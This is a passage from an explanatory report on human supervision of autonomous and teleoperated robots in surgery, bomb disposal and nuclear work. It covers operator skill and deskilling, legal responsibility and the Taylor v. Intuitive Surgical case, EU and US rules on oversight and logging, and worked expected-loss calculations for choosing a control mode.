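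### How experience changes a supervisor's decisions

Experience also affects when and how supervisors step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel, by giving the robot a point to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered.

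The 11 novices often stepped in as soon as the robot stalled, while the five experienced operators gave it more time to recover. The robot covered more ground with experienced operators than it did alone, but it did not do significantly better with novices. In one tunnel, the robot did better without any help.

Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10 and experienced operators 6.8. People with intermediate experience averaged 4.2, although their interventions worked better than the novices'. Supervisors' own confidence ratings are therefore a poor way to decide who is ready to take over.

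Five experienced operators are too few for firm conclusions, and the robot's main problem was getting stuck, which gives an operator time to wait. Stopping too early does little harm near a live bomb, where waiting too long may set it off. An operator who has learned to be patient with a search robot may need to unlearn that habit before supervising an arm that handles explosives.

Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help. That would work when the robot detects that it is stuck, but not when it has misidentified an object and carries on.

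### Four ways to protect the skill

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are already adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills. But Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". None of the four measures below has been shown to keep robot operators able to take over, though the evidence gives some guidance on how to use them.

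*Scheduled manual work.* Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that would be absurd. Twenty minutes in each of 200 shifts adds up to about 67 hours a year. Practice on real jobs reintroduces the routine errors of manual control, so it should be limited to tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as driving the robot back from a package. Practising only steering would mostly exercise the skill that the pilots had kept, so the operator should also practise finding the robot's position without the map and deciding what to do next.

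*Simulated failures.* In the closest thing to a test of this measure, seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults. A robot team should therefore vary the faults as well as stage them without warning.

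Operators can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge also recommended teaching general strategies, such as comparing a doubtful reading with an independent one. All five pilots who didn't check the altimeter this way strayed from their assigned height. Seven of the 11 who did check also strayed, so checking is only a first step.

Supervisors should be tested on taking over, with a pass mark based on the job. In the earlier example of an arm heading for a pipe, the arm would cause harm in 1.2 seconds. The nearby link and the brakes take up 0.25 seconds of that, leaving the supervisor 0.95 seconds to notice the fault and press stop. The test should also require the supervisor to explain what happened and to manually finish the job or withdraw the arm. Anyone who fails should not supervise alone until they have retrained and passed.

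A single pass proves little, since even someone who passes ten tests out of ten could have a true failure rate of up to about 26%. It's unclear how often to repeat the tests. Pilots may go almost two years without flying before they lose the right to fly by sight without passengers, but only six months before they lose the right to fly by instruments. Six months is a reasonable starting point for supervisors because, like pilots flying by instruments, they have to keep track of a situation they can't see directly.

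An operator's total hours can be a misleading record of how much they actually drove the robot. The pilots' 623 hours a year included very little flying without aids, and Beane's trainees could qualify without much time at the controls. The record should show who moved the arm, for which task and with which aids switched on, all of which the robot's software can log automatically. Keeping this record won't preserve anyone's skill, but it shows who needs practice before they fail a test or have an accident.

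Training can't help when a failure causes harm faster than a person can respond. Such failures need a safe stop or another reliable automatic response. Bainbridge argued that a plant should not be built if no such response exists and the harm would be unacceptable.

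## Assigning responsibility and keeping the records it needs

Even when a failure causes harm too quickly for anyone to respond, someone may still have to answer for it. That can mean explaining what happened, paying compensation, losing a licence or going to prison, and these can fall on different people. For example, a manufacturer may owe an injured patient money even though nobody did anything that deserves punishment.

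### One injury in three modes

Suppose a surgical robot cuts a patient's bile duct during a gallbladder removal. The hospital owns the robot and employs the surgeon. The table shows what each party might be held responsible for, although the law differs between countries and a court can divide the blame.

| | Teleoperation | Supervised autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Mistaking the duct, or moving carelessly | Approving the wrong target, or failing to stop an error she had time to stop | Choosing this robot for this patient |
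| Hospital | Its employee's negligence, and letting her operate without enough training | The same, and relying on a supervisor who could not react in time | Running the robot with nobody able to intervene |
| Manufacturer | Faulty controls, a hidden delay or missing warnings | The same, and wrong movements by the software | The same, and releasing software that needs a supervisor without saying so |

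Under supervised autonomy, who is responsible can depend on fractions of a second. Suppose the surgeon approves the right target, but the arm swerves at 50 mm per second towards the bile duct, 20 mm away, and reaches it in 0.4 seconds. The nearby supervisor in the earlier calculation needed 0.95 seconds to stop an arm, so it would be unfair to blame the surgeon for not stopping this one. The manufacturer let the arm move that fast, and the hospital relied on her to stop it when she didn't have time to.

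### Whether a machine's error can be nobody's fault

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. He started from the premise that responsibility requires control. An operating manual tells the operator how a machine will behave, so she accepts responsibility for using it as specified. If it behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible.

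A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from its own pictures which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not send it there, and the programmer can point out that the learning method was sound and the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Neither had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias expected such cases to multiply because society would not give up these machines.

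The argument is strongest for a machine that keeps learning after its release. If developers stop the training before release, they have a fixed program to test, and they decide how fast the machine may move and where people may use it. They may be unable to predict a particular error, but they can foresee that errors will occur. Kim and colleagues' gallbladder robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. A company that sold such a robot for unsupervised use would be responsible for that decision, even if no engineer could have predicted which clip would go wrong.

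The law doesn't always require close control either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that strict liability, which applies without proof of carelessness, needs only a fairly simple causal link. Employers are commonly liable for their employees' negligence even if they never touched the controls. Criminal responsibility, by contrast, usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently.

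Nuclear law goes further. In Japan and under the main international conventions, the company that operates a nuclear plant is liable for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault. If a robotic arm at Fukushima released radioactive material, victims would claim against TEPCO whether a person or software had been moving the arm. The gap that Matthias described is therefore mainly about blame, since the law can still provide compensation. But victims can be compensated without anyone learning why the accident happened.

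### When the nearest person takes the blame

A person who was watching the machine may get too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares her to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They did this because the control room had no direct reading of the cooling water, and the tank they had to infer it from stayed full. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

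Another example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off because Uber's software was driving. Days later, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

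Certification can have the same effect. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. An instruction in a robot manual to "remain attentive at all times" could shift blame to the supervisor in the same way, without making it any easier for her to stop the arm.

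Elish chose well-known accidents and studied public blame more than court rulings, so her cases don't show how often this happens. The people in them were also partly at fault. The Uber driver was looking down shortly before the crash, and police believed she had been streaming a television show.

Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer's software. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. This suggests that an operator is most likely to be blamed unfairly in the first days after an accident, when little else is known. A record that investigators can read within hours could protect her or show that she was at fault.

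### Conditions for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments want people to keep control over the use of force but don't agree on what that means. A person's presence isn't enough, because she may lack the information, time or understanding to make a difference.

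The first condition, *tracking*, is that the machine responds to the facts and human reasons that matter. One example is software that appeared to be very good at telling wolves from huskies in photographs but was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Surgical software could fail in the same way if it found the bile duct by the colour of the surrounding fat. It might succeed in every test and then fail on a patient with inflamed tissue. A surgeon watching the arm would see no sign of the problem until the arm went to the wrong place.

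The second condition, *tracing*, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the machine understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person's responsibility can begin long before the accident. A drunk driver who can't control the car is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a surgeon who agrees to supervise an arm that she knows she can't stop in time may be responsible for agreeing, and her manager for asking. Designers have to make it possible for her to find out whether she can stop the arm in time before she agrees to supervise it.

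Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about whose reasons the machine should follow. The hospital may want a faster operation, for example, and the surgeon a more cautious one. In a large company, the necessary understanding may be spread over several teams, so no single person has it. Before a job, a site can check that someone does by naming the person who understands the robot's limits and has the authority to refuse to use it. If nobody qualifies, the site isn't ready to use the robot in any mode.

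### When the delay or the display causes the error

Even when one person commands every movement, her command may be only part of the cause of an accident, so teleoperation may pass these tests less easily than it seems to. Suppose the surgeon moves an instrument at 20 mm per second with a delay of 300 ms. If she stops when her screen shows the tip reaching the edge of the bile duct, the tip ends up 6 mm past that edge. A log of only her hand movements would show that she steered the instrument into the duct, but not the delay.

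If the log included the delay, investigators would also have to ask whether anyone told her how long it was, whether it had grown since the operation began, and whether the system warned her. If she knew about the delay and carried on at the same speed, much of the responsibility is hers. More of it falls on the hospital or the manufacturer if the system didn't show her the delay.

Matthias discusses a similar case before he turns to machines that learn. A technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle by remote control, but radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias concludes that neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible. That conclusion is too quick if a manager ordered the technician to keep driving in the storm, because the manager could then be responsible. Still, the case shows that people can lose control of a teleoperated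 machine even when it has no learning software.

The controls can also make it unclear who is in command. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. Elish describes how one pilot then pushed his control stick forward while the other pulled back, neither aware of what the other was doing. The sticks gave no feedback about the other pilot's movements or about which pilot was in control. The plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Remote surgery with a second console at the bedside could cause the same confusion unless both consoles show who has control.

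Teleoperation makes it clearer who gave a command, but it clarifies who is responsible only when the image, delay and controls matched what the operator had reason to expect.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

Knowing who moved the instrument may settle little about responsibility, as the Washington Supreme Court case *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017) shows. In September 2008 a surgeon in Washington State used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. According to the court, the surgeon had done 80 to 100 of these operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under another surgeon's guidance. This was his first robotic operation without that guidance.

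The manufacturer, Intuitive, advised surgeons to start with simple cases. It told them to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and to tilt the patient steeply head-down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had already had three operations on his lower abdomen, and the surgeon did not tilt him steeply because of his weight. Taylor's rectum tore during the operation. He needed a colostomy bag, could no longer walk unaided, and died about four years later.

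Taylor sued the surgeon, the surgeon's partner, their practice, the hospital and Intuitive. All but Intuitive settled before the trial. The judge dismissed every claim against Intuitive except the claim that its warnings were inadequate. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. The appeal concerned whether Intuitive should also have warned the hospital.

The state Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Intuitive should have warned the hospital about the robot's risks, Associated Press' *Justices* reports. The hospital decided which surgeons could use the robot, and it had approved this one after the two guided operations that Intuitive required. Two other hospitals in the state required three or four, and experts at the trial said that surgeons gain confidence only after 150 to 250 operations. The court reasoned that a hospital can't set sensible requirements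 without knowing the risks. It also held that strict liability applied to the warnings, and ordered a new trial more than eight years after the operation.

Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling would reach. The law firm Morrison Foerster called it an outlier that courts in other states were unlikely to follow. An article on JD Supra, a legal news site, said it might affect any manufacturer that sells through intermediaries. The case itself was about training, the choice of patient and who had received which warning. Even a perfect log of the surgeon's hand movements would not have settled these questions, so a hospital also needs to keep its training records and the warnings it has received.

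So much responsibility fell to the hospital because of how US regulators divide their work. Yang and colleagues note that the FDA regulates medical devices but leaves the practice of medicine to the medical profession. The FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) explains that the agency cleared the da Vinci and similar machines as moderate-risk surgical tools after tests on representative tasks, not on every operation. Others had to decide whether a particular surgeon was ready for a particular patient.

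A robot that made medical decisions would fall on both sides of this divide. Yang and colleagues suggested that the FDA could certify its design while the medical profession licensed it as a "robotic surgeon". Manufacturers may prefer to keep a surgeon formally in control. A survey cited by Yang and colleagues found that bringing a device to market cost an average of $31 million through the usual FDA route and $94 million through the stricter route for high-risk devices.

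### Rules and dates as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct rules on oversight and logging. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires designs that let people understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override it and bring it to a safe stop. It also mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

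Neither article yet binds the robots discussed here. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as employment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It also moved machinery out of the main AI Act regime. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

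Some robots will be exempt from the rules for longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The law firm Cooley (2026) gives a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, or teleoperated robots that contain no AI. A hospital that wants a log of the surgeon's hand controller will therefore have to ask for one in the contract.

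The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A manufacturer with a good log can better answer such a claim.

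US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to steer or watch the weapon. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to a robot that only inspects packages. A disruptor that a technician aims and fires is not an autonomous weapon. It is less clear whether the directive would apply to a robot that chose an object and fired a disruptor at it unaided, because the directive was written for weapons and a disruptor is a disposal tool.

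Nuclear regulators have so far issued guidance on AI but few binding rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's plan for 2023 to 2027 describes levels of autonomy, from software that offers insights to machines that decide without human intervention. The commission expects to examine the higher levels more closely. In September 2024 the British, Canadian and US regulators published shared principles for AI in nuclear work. The company that holds the site's licence remains responsible for safety, however much autonomy its robots have.

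### The minimum record

No current rule gives a buyer a complete list of what to record. Investigators would need at least the following to reconstruct an incident in any mode.

| Record, with times | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Commands from the hand controller | What the person told the robot to do |
| The software's proposals and commands, including proposals a person rejected | What the software was about to do, and who approved it |
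| Joint positions and contact forces | What the arm did |
| Camera and sensor views, with the time of capture and the time of display | What the person could see, and how late |
| Who or what controlled each function | Whose command moved the arm |
| Warnings, takeover requests and completed takeovers | Whether the person had time to respond |
| Safe-stop triggers, with the measured value, the limit and any override | Whether the automatic protection worked |
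| Software version and settings | Which program to test afterwards |

In shared control, the log should record the operator's command before and after the software changed it. Otherwise investigators can't tell whether she steered towards the duct or the software redirected her movement there.

All the times should come from synchronised clocks. If the console's clock is 200 ms ahead of the robot's, the log can show the surgeon pressing stop after the cut even though she pressed it before. An arm moving at 50 mm per second would travel 10 mm in that time.

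Storage is not a serious obstacle. Two video streams at 5 megabits per second each take up 13.5 gigabytes in a three-hour operation. Fifty other measurements, each recorded a thousand times a second at four bytes per reading, add about 2 gigabytes. A bomb-disposal robot should send a copy of these records to the van as it works, because an explosion could destroy the copy on board. It also needs the onboard copy in case the link fails.

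To find out why a neural network chose a movement, investigators can rerun the same software on the saved pictures, changing one thing at a time, such as the lighting or the colour of the tissue. This can show whether the software was responding to the wrong feature, as with the snow in the wolf pictures.

Under the AI Act, companies will generally have to keep logs for at least six months, which is too short for many injury claims. Taylor sued a year after his operation, and the product liability directive generally gives people three years to claim from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Three years is a sensible minimum for records of routine jobs, but a site should keep the record of any injury, takeover or safe stop until the deadline for claims has passed. The site should hold its own readable copy, since the manufacturer may be one of the parties under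 investigation.

A site can test its records before a real failure by staging one with a dummy package or an artificial organ, then giving the log to someone who wasn't there. That person should be able to tell from the log who or what was in control at the moment of contact, what was on the screen, and whether anyone had time to stop the arm.

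## Choosing a control mode for a robotic job, with a worked calculation

Checks of delay, skill and records can each rule out a control mode, but they often leave more than one. The site then has to estimate which remaining mode would do the least harm on the job, and a short calculation can help.

In this invented example, a robot in a nuclear waste store has to lift old cans off a shelf, read their labels, pack them into a container and seal it. Most cans are sound, but occasionally one is so rusted that it will split under the gripper's normal force. An operator could drive the robot, or software could drive it while a supervisor watches.

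### The procedure in order

1. Split the job into functions. Here they are finding a can, reading its label, gripping it, carrying it, placing it and sealing the container.
2. Mark the functions that nobody can undo. Sealing is one, and so is closing the gripper on a rusted can. A person should approve these actions beforehand, even if software carries them out.
3. Check that a person can notice a fault and stop the arm before it does harm. If not, the function needs a slower arm or a safe stop.
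4. Estimate how often each mode makes routine errors, and how often the job will present an unfamiliar situation, such as a rusted can.
5. Stage failures to find out whether the people who would take over can do so.
6. Name the person who answers for the job and has the authority to refuse it.
7. Choose a mode for each function, with particular care where software would start making decisions for people.
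8. Write down what evidence would change the choice.

The stopping-time check and the takeover test set limits that the calculation can't override, however rarely the software makes mistakes.

A NASA team used limits in a similar way for a planned spacecraft. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, by Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, describes a questionnaire that designers, programmers and operators answer for each function. The questions cover how much time is available, how likely an unplanned situation is, and whether a person who overrode the computer could find a solution. Half the questionnaire gives the highest level of autonomy people would trust, and the other half gives the level that best balances costs and benefits. The team used the lower of the two. Launch functions tended to be more automated than others because they leave so little time, while decision-making tended to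 be the least automated part of every flight phase. The scores were still uncalibrated, so the team could use them to rank functions but not to determine exactly how much autonomy each should have.

The NASA team worded some questions so that a high answer favoured autonomy and others so that it favoured human control. This made it harder for people to steer the result towards the answer they wanted. A manager who wants to buy the robot could also skew a site's calculation by supplying the numbers, so several people should agree on the costs before anyone runs it.

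### Calculating the expected loss

For each mode, the calculation is:

expected loss per job = (steps × error rate × cost of an error) + (chance of an unfamiliar situation × chance it is missed × cost of the resulting harm)

The earlier comparison of errors counted only automation failures, so its second part was zero for teleoperation. This comparison counts unfamiliar situations, which an operator also encounters and may miss.

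The numbers in this example are illustrative. The job has 40 steps. An ordinary error, such as knocking a can over, counts as 1 unit of loss, which could stand for ten minutes of extra work. A burst can counts as 200 units, or about 33 hours. One job in 100 includes an unfamiliar situation. An operator makes an error on 1% of steps and catches 90% of unfamiliar situations in time. The software makes an error on 0.4% of steps, and the supervisor catches a share *r* of the unfamiliar situations.

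Teleoperation therefore loses 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 units per job. Supervised autonomy loses 0.16 + 2(1 − *r*), which is lower only if *r* is above 0.78.

| Mode | Loss from routine errors | Loss from missed situations | Total per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, operator catches 90% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Supervised autonomy, supervisor catches 90% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Supervised autonomy, supervisor catches 78% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
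| Supervised autonomy, supervisor catches 50% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Full autonomy, nobody catches any | 0.16 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

The software makes fewer than half as many routine errors, but it does more harm overall if the supervisor misses one in four unfamiliar situations.

The site can switch modes during the job. Suppose software carries out the 30 steps that move cans through free space, and an operator does the ten that involve gripping and placing. Routine errors contribute 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22. If every unfamiliar situation arises during handling, where the operator still catches 90%, the total is 0.42. This is lower than the total for teleoperation, and lower than the total for supervised autonomy unless the supervisor catches more than 87%. This calculation assumes that handing over control adds no errors.

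Some experimental evidence supports mixing modes. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) had people take a simulated robot through a maze. The researchers disturbed the robot's sensors in one area and gave the person a puzzle to solve in another. The 23 people with usable data averaged 2.43 collisions when they drove the robot and 0.61 when they only set destinations. When they could switch freely between the two, they averaged 0.57 collisions and finished fastest.

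Their results also show that the choice of control mode depends heavily on how serious an error is. Driving took 430 seconds on average and setting destinations took 484. The researchers added a penalty of 10 seconds for each collision, which left driving ahead. Setting destinations would have come out ahead with a penalty of more than about 30 seconds. A 10-second penalty may be reasonable for hitting a wall, but it would be far too small for hitting a can of radioactive waste.

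The formula also leaves out the demand on people's time. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) accounts for this with a system that estimates how well each controller will perform and calls on a person only when needed. But these estimates are likely to be least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where a person is most needed.

### How much a supervisor might catch

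To catch a problem, a supervisor must detect it, identify it and correct it. These three steps come from a 1976 analysis described in a review by MITRE, a US research organisation. A supervisor who detects 95% of problems, correctly identifies 90% of those and corrects 90% of the ones she has identified catches 77% overall, just below the 78% needed in the example.

Driving research gives one measured figure for *r*. In test-track experiments described in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes before a bag or a stationary car appeared in their path. Twenty-one of them (28%) crashed while looking at the object, even though some had received reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits. If avoiding the crash counts as a catch, the drivers' *r* was about 0.72, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.61 to 0.82.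 A robot's supervisor could do better or worse, but the result is a reason not to assume 0.9. Because these drivers crashed with their eyes on the object, a camera that tracks a supervisor's eyes can't establish that she is ready to act.

Operators probably catch more than supervisors do, as the example assumes. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research in which people detected more failures when automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the work manually.

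Supervisors can also spoil jobs that were going well. Shen, Chen and colleagues (*Body and Soul*, 2026) ran a robot's control software on 200 simulated household scenes with and without an AI supervisor, which could reword the robot's instructions or briefly take over the arm. The supervisor rescued 37 of the 85 runs that had failed without it, but 11 of the 115 that had succeeded now failed. Overall success rose from 57.5% to 70.5%.

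Supervision helps only if it rescues more runs than it spoils, and a better robot leaves fewer to rescue. If the supervisor kept rescuing and spoiling runs at the rates in this experiment, supervision would lower the success rate of any robot that succeeded alone on more than about 82% of tasks. Those rates might well change with a better robot, and some runs may have changed outcome by chance. Still, a site should record the jobs that interventions spoil as well as the ones they save.

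Recovering from a problem was harder than spotting it. In a separate check by Shen and colleagues, 22 of 35 failed attempts at a skill still did not reach their goal after the supervisor stepped in. This is another reason to include finishing the job in a takeover test.

### If unfamiliar situations are rarer

Now suppose that only one job in 1,000 includes an unfamiliar situation. Teleoperation loses 0.42 units per job. Autonomy loses 0.36 if *r* is zero, so it is the better choice even with nobody watching. The table gives the share a supervisor would have to catch at other frequencies.

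| Jobs with an unfamiliar situation | Loss under teleoperation | Share the supervisor must catch for autonomy to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.40 | More than 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.60 | More than 78% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.50 | More than 66% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.44 | More than 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.42 | Any share, even zero |

So the same robot might suit an airfield full of standard munitions but not a homemade bomb, and how often unfamiliar situations arise is one of the most valuable things to measure before buying a robot.

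But the supervisor's catch rate is likely to fall as these situations become rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians missed cancers in a set with 1% prevalence that they found in a set with 50% prevalence. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), well below 1% of real cancer screenings and airport baggage checks contain a target, so these jobs resemble the lower rows of the table.

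Suppose a supervisor catches 90% of unfamiliar situations when they occur in one job in 100, but only 60% when they occur in one in 1,000. The average harm from her misses would fall from 0.20 to 0.08 units per job as the situations became rarer, but it would fall to 0.02 if she still caught 90%. A site that measured her catch rate with frequent tests would overestimate how many of the rarer situations she catches.

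The evidence for planting test cases as a remedy is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect has been hard to reduce in most research, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than screening everything twice. Staged failures are still worth running to measure *r*, but a site can't rely on them to raise it.

### Adding a safe stop

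A force limit could halt the gripper when a can starts to give way. Suppose this safe stop catches 95% of the unfamiliar situations that people miss, and that these situations again occur in one job in 100.

| Mode | Loss without the safe stop | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, operator catches 90% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Supervised autonomy, supervisor catches 78% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Full autonomy | 2.16 | 0.26 |

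The safe stop makes far more difference than a modest improvement in the supervisor. It also helps the operator, so a fair comparison includes it in both modes. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) uses the term "safeguarded teleoperation" when the system limits where an operator can drive a ground robot. A supplier who compares an autonomous robot that has a safe stop with a teleoperated one that doesn't is partly measuring the value of the safe stop.

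Recent monitoring software gives some idea of whether 95% is realistic, although these programs learned from examples rather than following fixed rules. The monitor in *FRAMES* (2026) detected 48 of 50 failures by a humanoid robot. The one in *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) caught 15 of 18 failures on a real robot and 11 of 12 in simulation. If both modes have the safe stop and nobody watches the autonomous robot, the stop has to catch about 87% of failures for autonomy to be the better choice. *RoboMonitor*'s rate on the real robot was 83%, but with only 18 failures the true rate could be from about 59% to 96%.

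Detection may also come too late. The *FRAMES* monitor detected every dropped object, but by the time a can of waste has fallen, the harm may be done. The 95% in the example must therefore count only situations in which the robot stops before the can splits.

The choice also depends on false alarms. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives an expected-value test for whether a person or a machine should detect failures, and the test requires the false-alarm rate of each. The *FRAMES* monitor wrongly rejected 4 of 50 successful runs. At that rate, if ten of 1,000 jobs had real problems, the other 990 would produce about 79 false alarms, or roughly eight for each real problem. A supervisor who sees that many false alarms may start to dismiss the alarms.

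### When the safer mode is harder to oversee

With the safe stop fitted, full autonomy has an expected loss of 0.26 units per job, against 0.41 for teleoperation. By this measure, full autonomy is safer, even though nobody can oversee it. Keeping an operator at the controls adds 0.15 units of expected loss per job, equivalent to 15 extra ordinary errors in every 100 jobs.

A design standard from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, would discourage that trade. It allows designers to automate a function only if doing so improves performance without reducing people's involvement or situation awareness. Taken literally, the rule would exclude most supervised autonomy, because a supervisor is less involved than an operator. In the example, following it would mean keeping the mode that does more harm on average.

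The average can hide a difference in how often rare, severe harm occurs, though. In the version without a safe stop, where one job in 1,000 includes an unfamiliar situation, 10,000 teleoperated jobs would produce about 4,000 ordinary errors and one burst can. The same number of unsupervised autonomous jobs would produce about 1,600 ordinary errors and ten burst cans. Autonomy has the lower average harm only because a burst can is counted as 200 units. If it were counted as more than about 267, teleoperation would have the lower average. If the rare harm were a death, few people would accept nine more deaths in return for 2,400 fewer ordinary errors.

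Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A site could first set a maximum acceptable chance of serious harm, then use the formula only to compare modes that stay below it.

When two modes have similar estimated losses, the one that is easier to oversee is the better choice, because a person who is watching or steering can discover that the estimates were wrong. If the difference is large and based on good measurements, the site should choose the safer mode and keep a supervisor if she does more good than harm. In the example with the safe stop, a supervisor who caught half of the unfamiliar situations would reduce the loss from 0.26 to 0.21.

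### The weakest numbers

Few sites have measured *r*, but a rough estimate is feasible. To show with 95% confidence that *r* exceeds 0.78, a site would need its supervisors to catch 13 out of 13 staged failures. The most realistic test is each person's first failure after a long run of normal work, so the site would ideally test 13 people. A small site may have to combine its results with those from other sites that use the same robot.

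It is harder to know how often software will meet something it can't handle. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) note in their shared principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), that engineers have no way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. They suggest keeping its outputs within limits set by simpler, conventional systems. If 100 trial jobs contain no unfamiliar situations, the true frequency could still be as high as about 3 in 100. At that frequency, the supervisor would have to catch more than 86% of these situations.

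Failures can also be correlated. The calculation with the safe stop assumes that the stop catches the same share of situations whether or not the supervisor notices them. On that assumption, if the supervisor catches 80% and the safe stop 95%, both miss 1%. But if both depend on the same dirty camera, they may miss the same situations, and the share that both miss could be as high as 5%. A force sensor gives better protection than a second program that analyses the same picture. Several robots with the same software can also fail together, which doesn't change the average loss per job but makes the loss on the worst day much larger.

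The formula also does not explain how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a critic that models of automation levels may describe operators in complex systems poorly, leaving a gap between what the models predict and what is observed. A site should therefore use its own measurements in the formula, then rerun it with the least certain numbers halved and doubled. If the preferred mode changes, the site needs better data more than a more elaborate formula.

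### Signs of a wrong choice

Records from the first few months can show that a mode doesn't suit the job, often before anyone gets hurt.

| Sign | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers come after the contact they should have prevented | The supervisor can't respond in time | Slow the arm or add a safe stop |
| Supervisors never intervene | Problems are rarer than expected, or people are missing them | Check the recordings and stage a failure |
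| Supervisors intervene on most jobs | The software can't do that function reliably | Return the function to an operator |
| Jobs often go worse after a takeover | Supervisors step in needlessly or lack practice | Retrain them and review when they step in |
| People ignore or bypass the safe stop | It gives too many false alarms | Correct the limit before the next job |
| Operators make most of their errors on repetitive steps | Hand control is a poor match for those steps | Try software on them, with a supervisor |

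If one job in 100 includes an unfamiliar situation, there is only about a 5% chance that 300 jobs in a row contain none. If a supervisor goes 300 jobs without intervening, either the one-in-100 estimate was too high or she has probably missed something, so her record doesn't prove that the robot is reliable.

In interviews after the search missions, operators told Robinson and colleagues that they took control because time was running out or a robot clearly couldn't do something, but one also mentioned "panic", and mood played a part. If supervisors often can't say what the robot did to make them take over, the number of takeovers is a poor measure of how well the software works.

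When the robots explored alone, the operators also identified moments when they would have intervened if they could. Any site that tries full autonomy can collect the same evidence by having someone watch the recordings and mark these moments. If intervening at a few of them would have prevented serious harm, the robot needs a supervisor.

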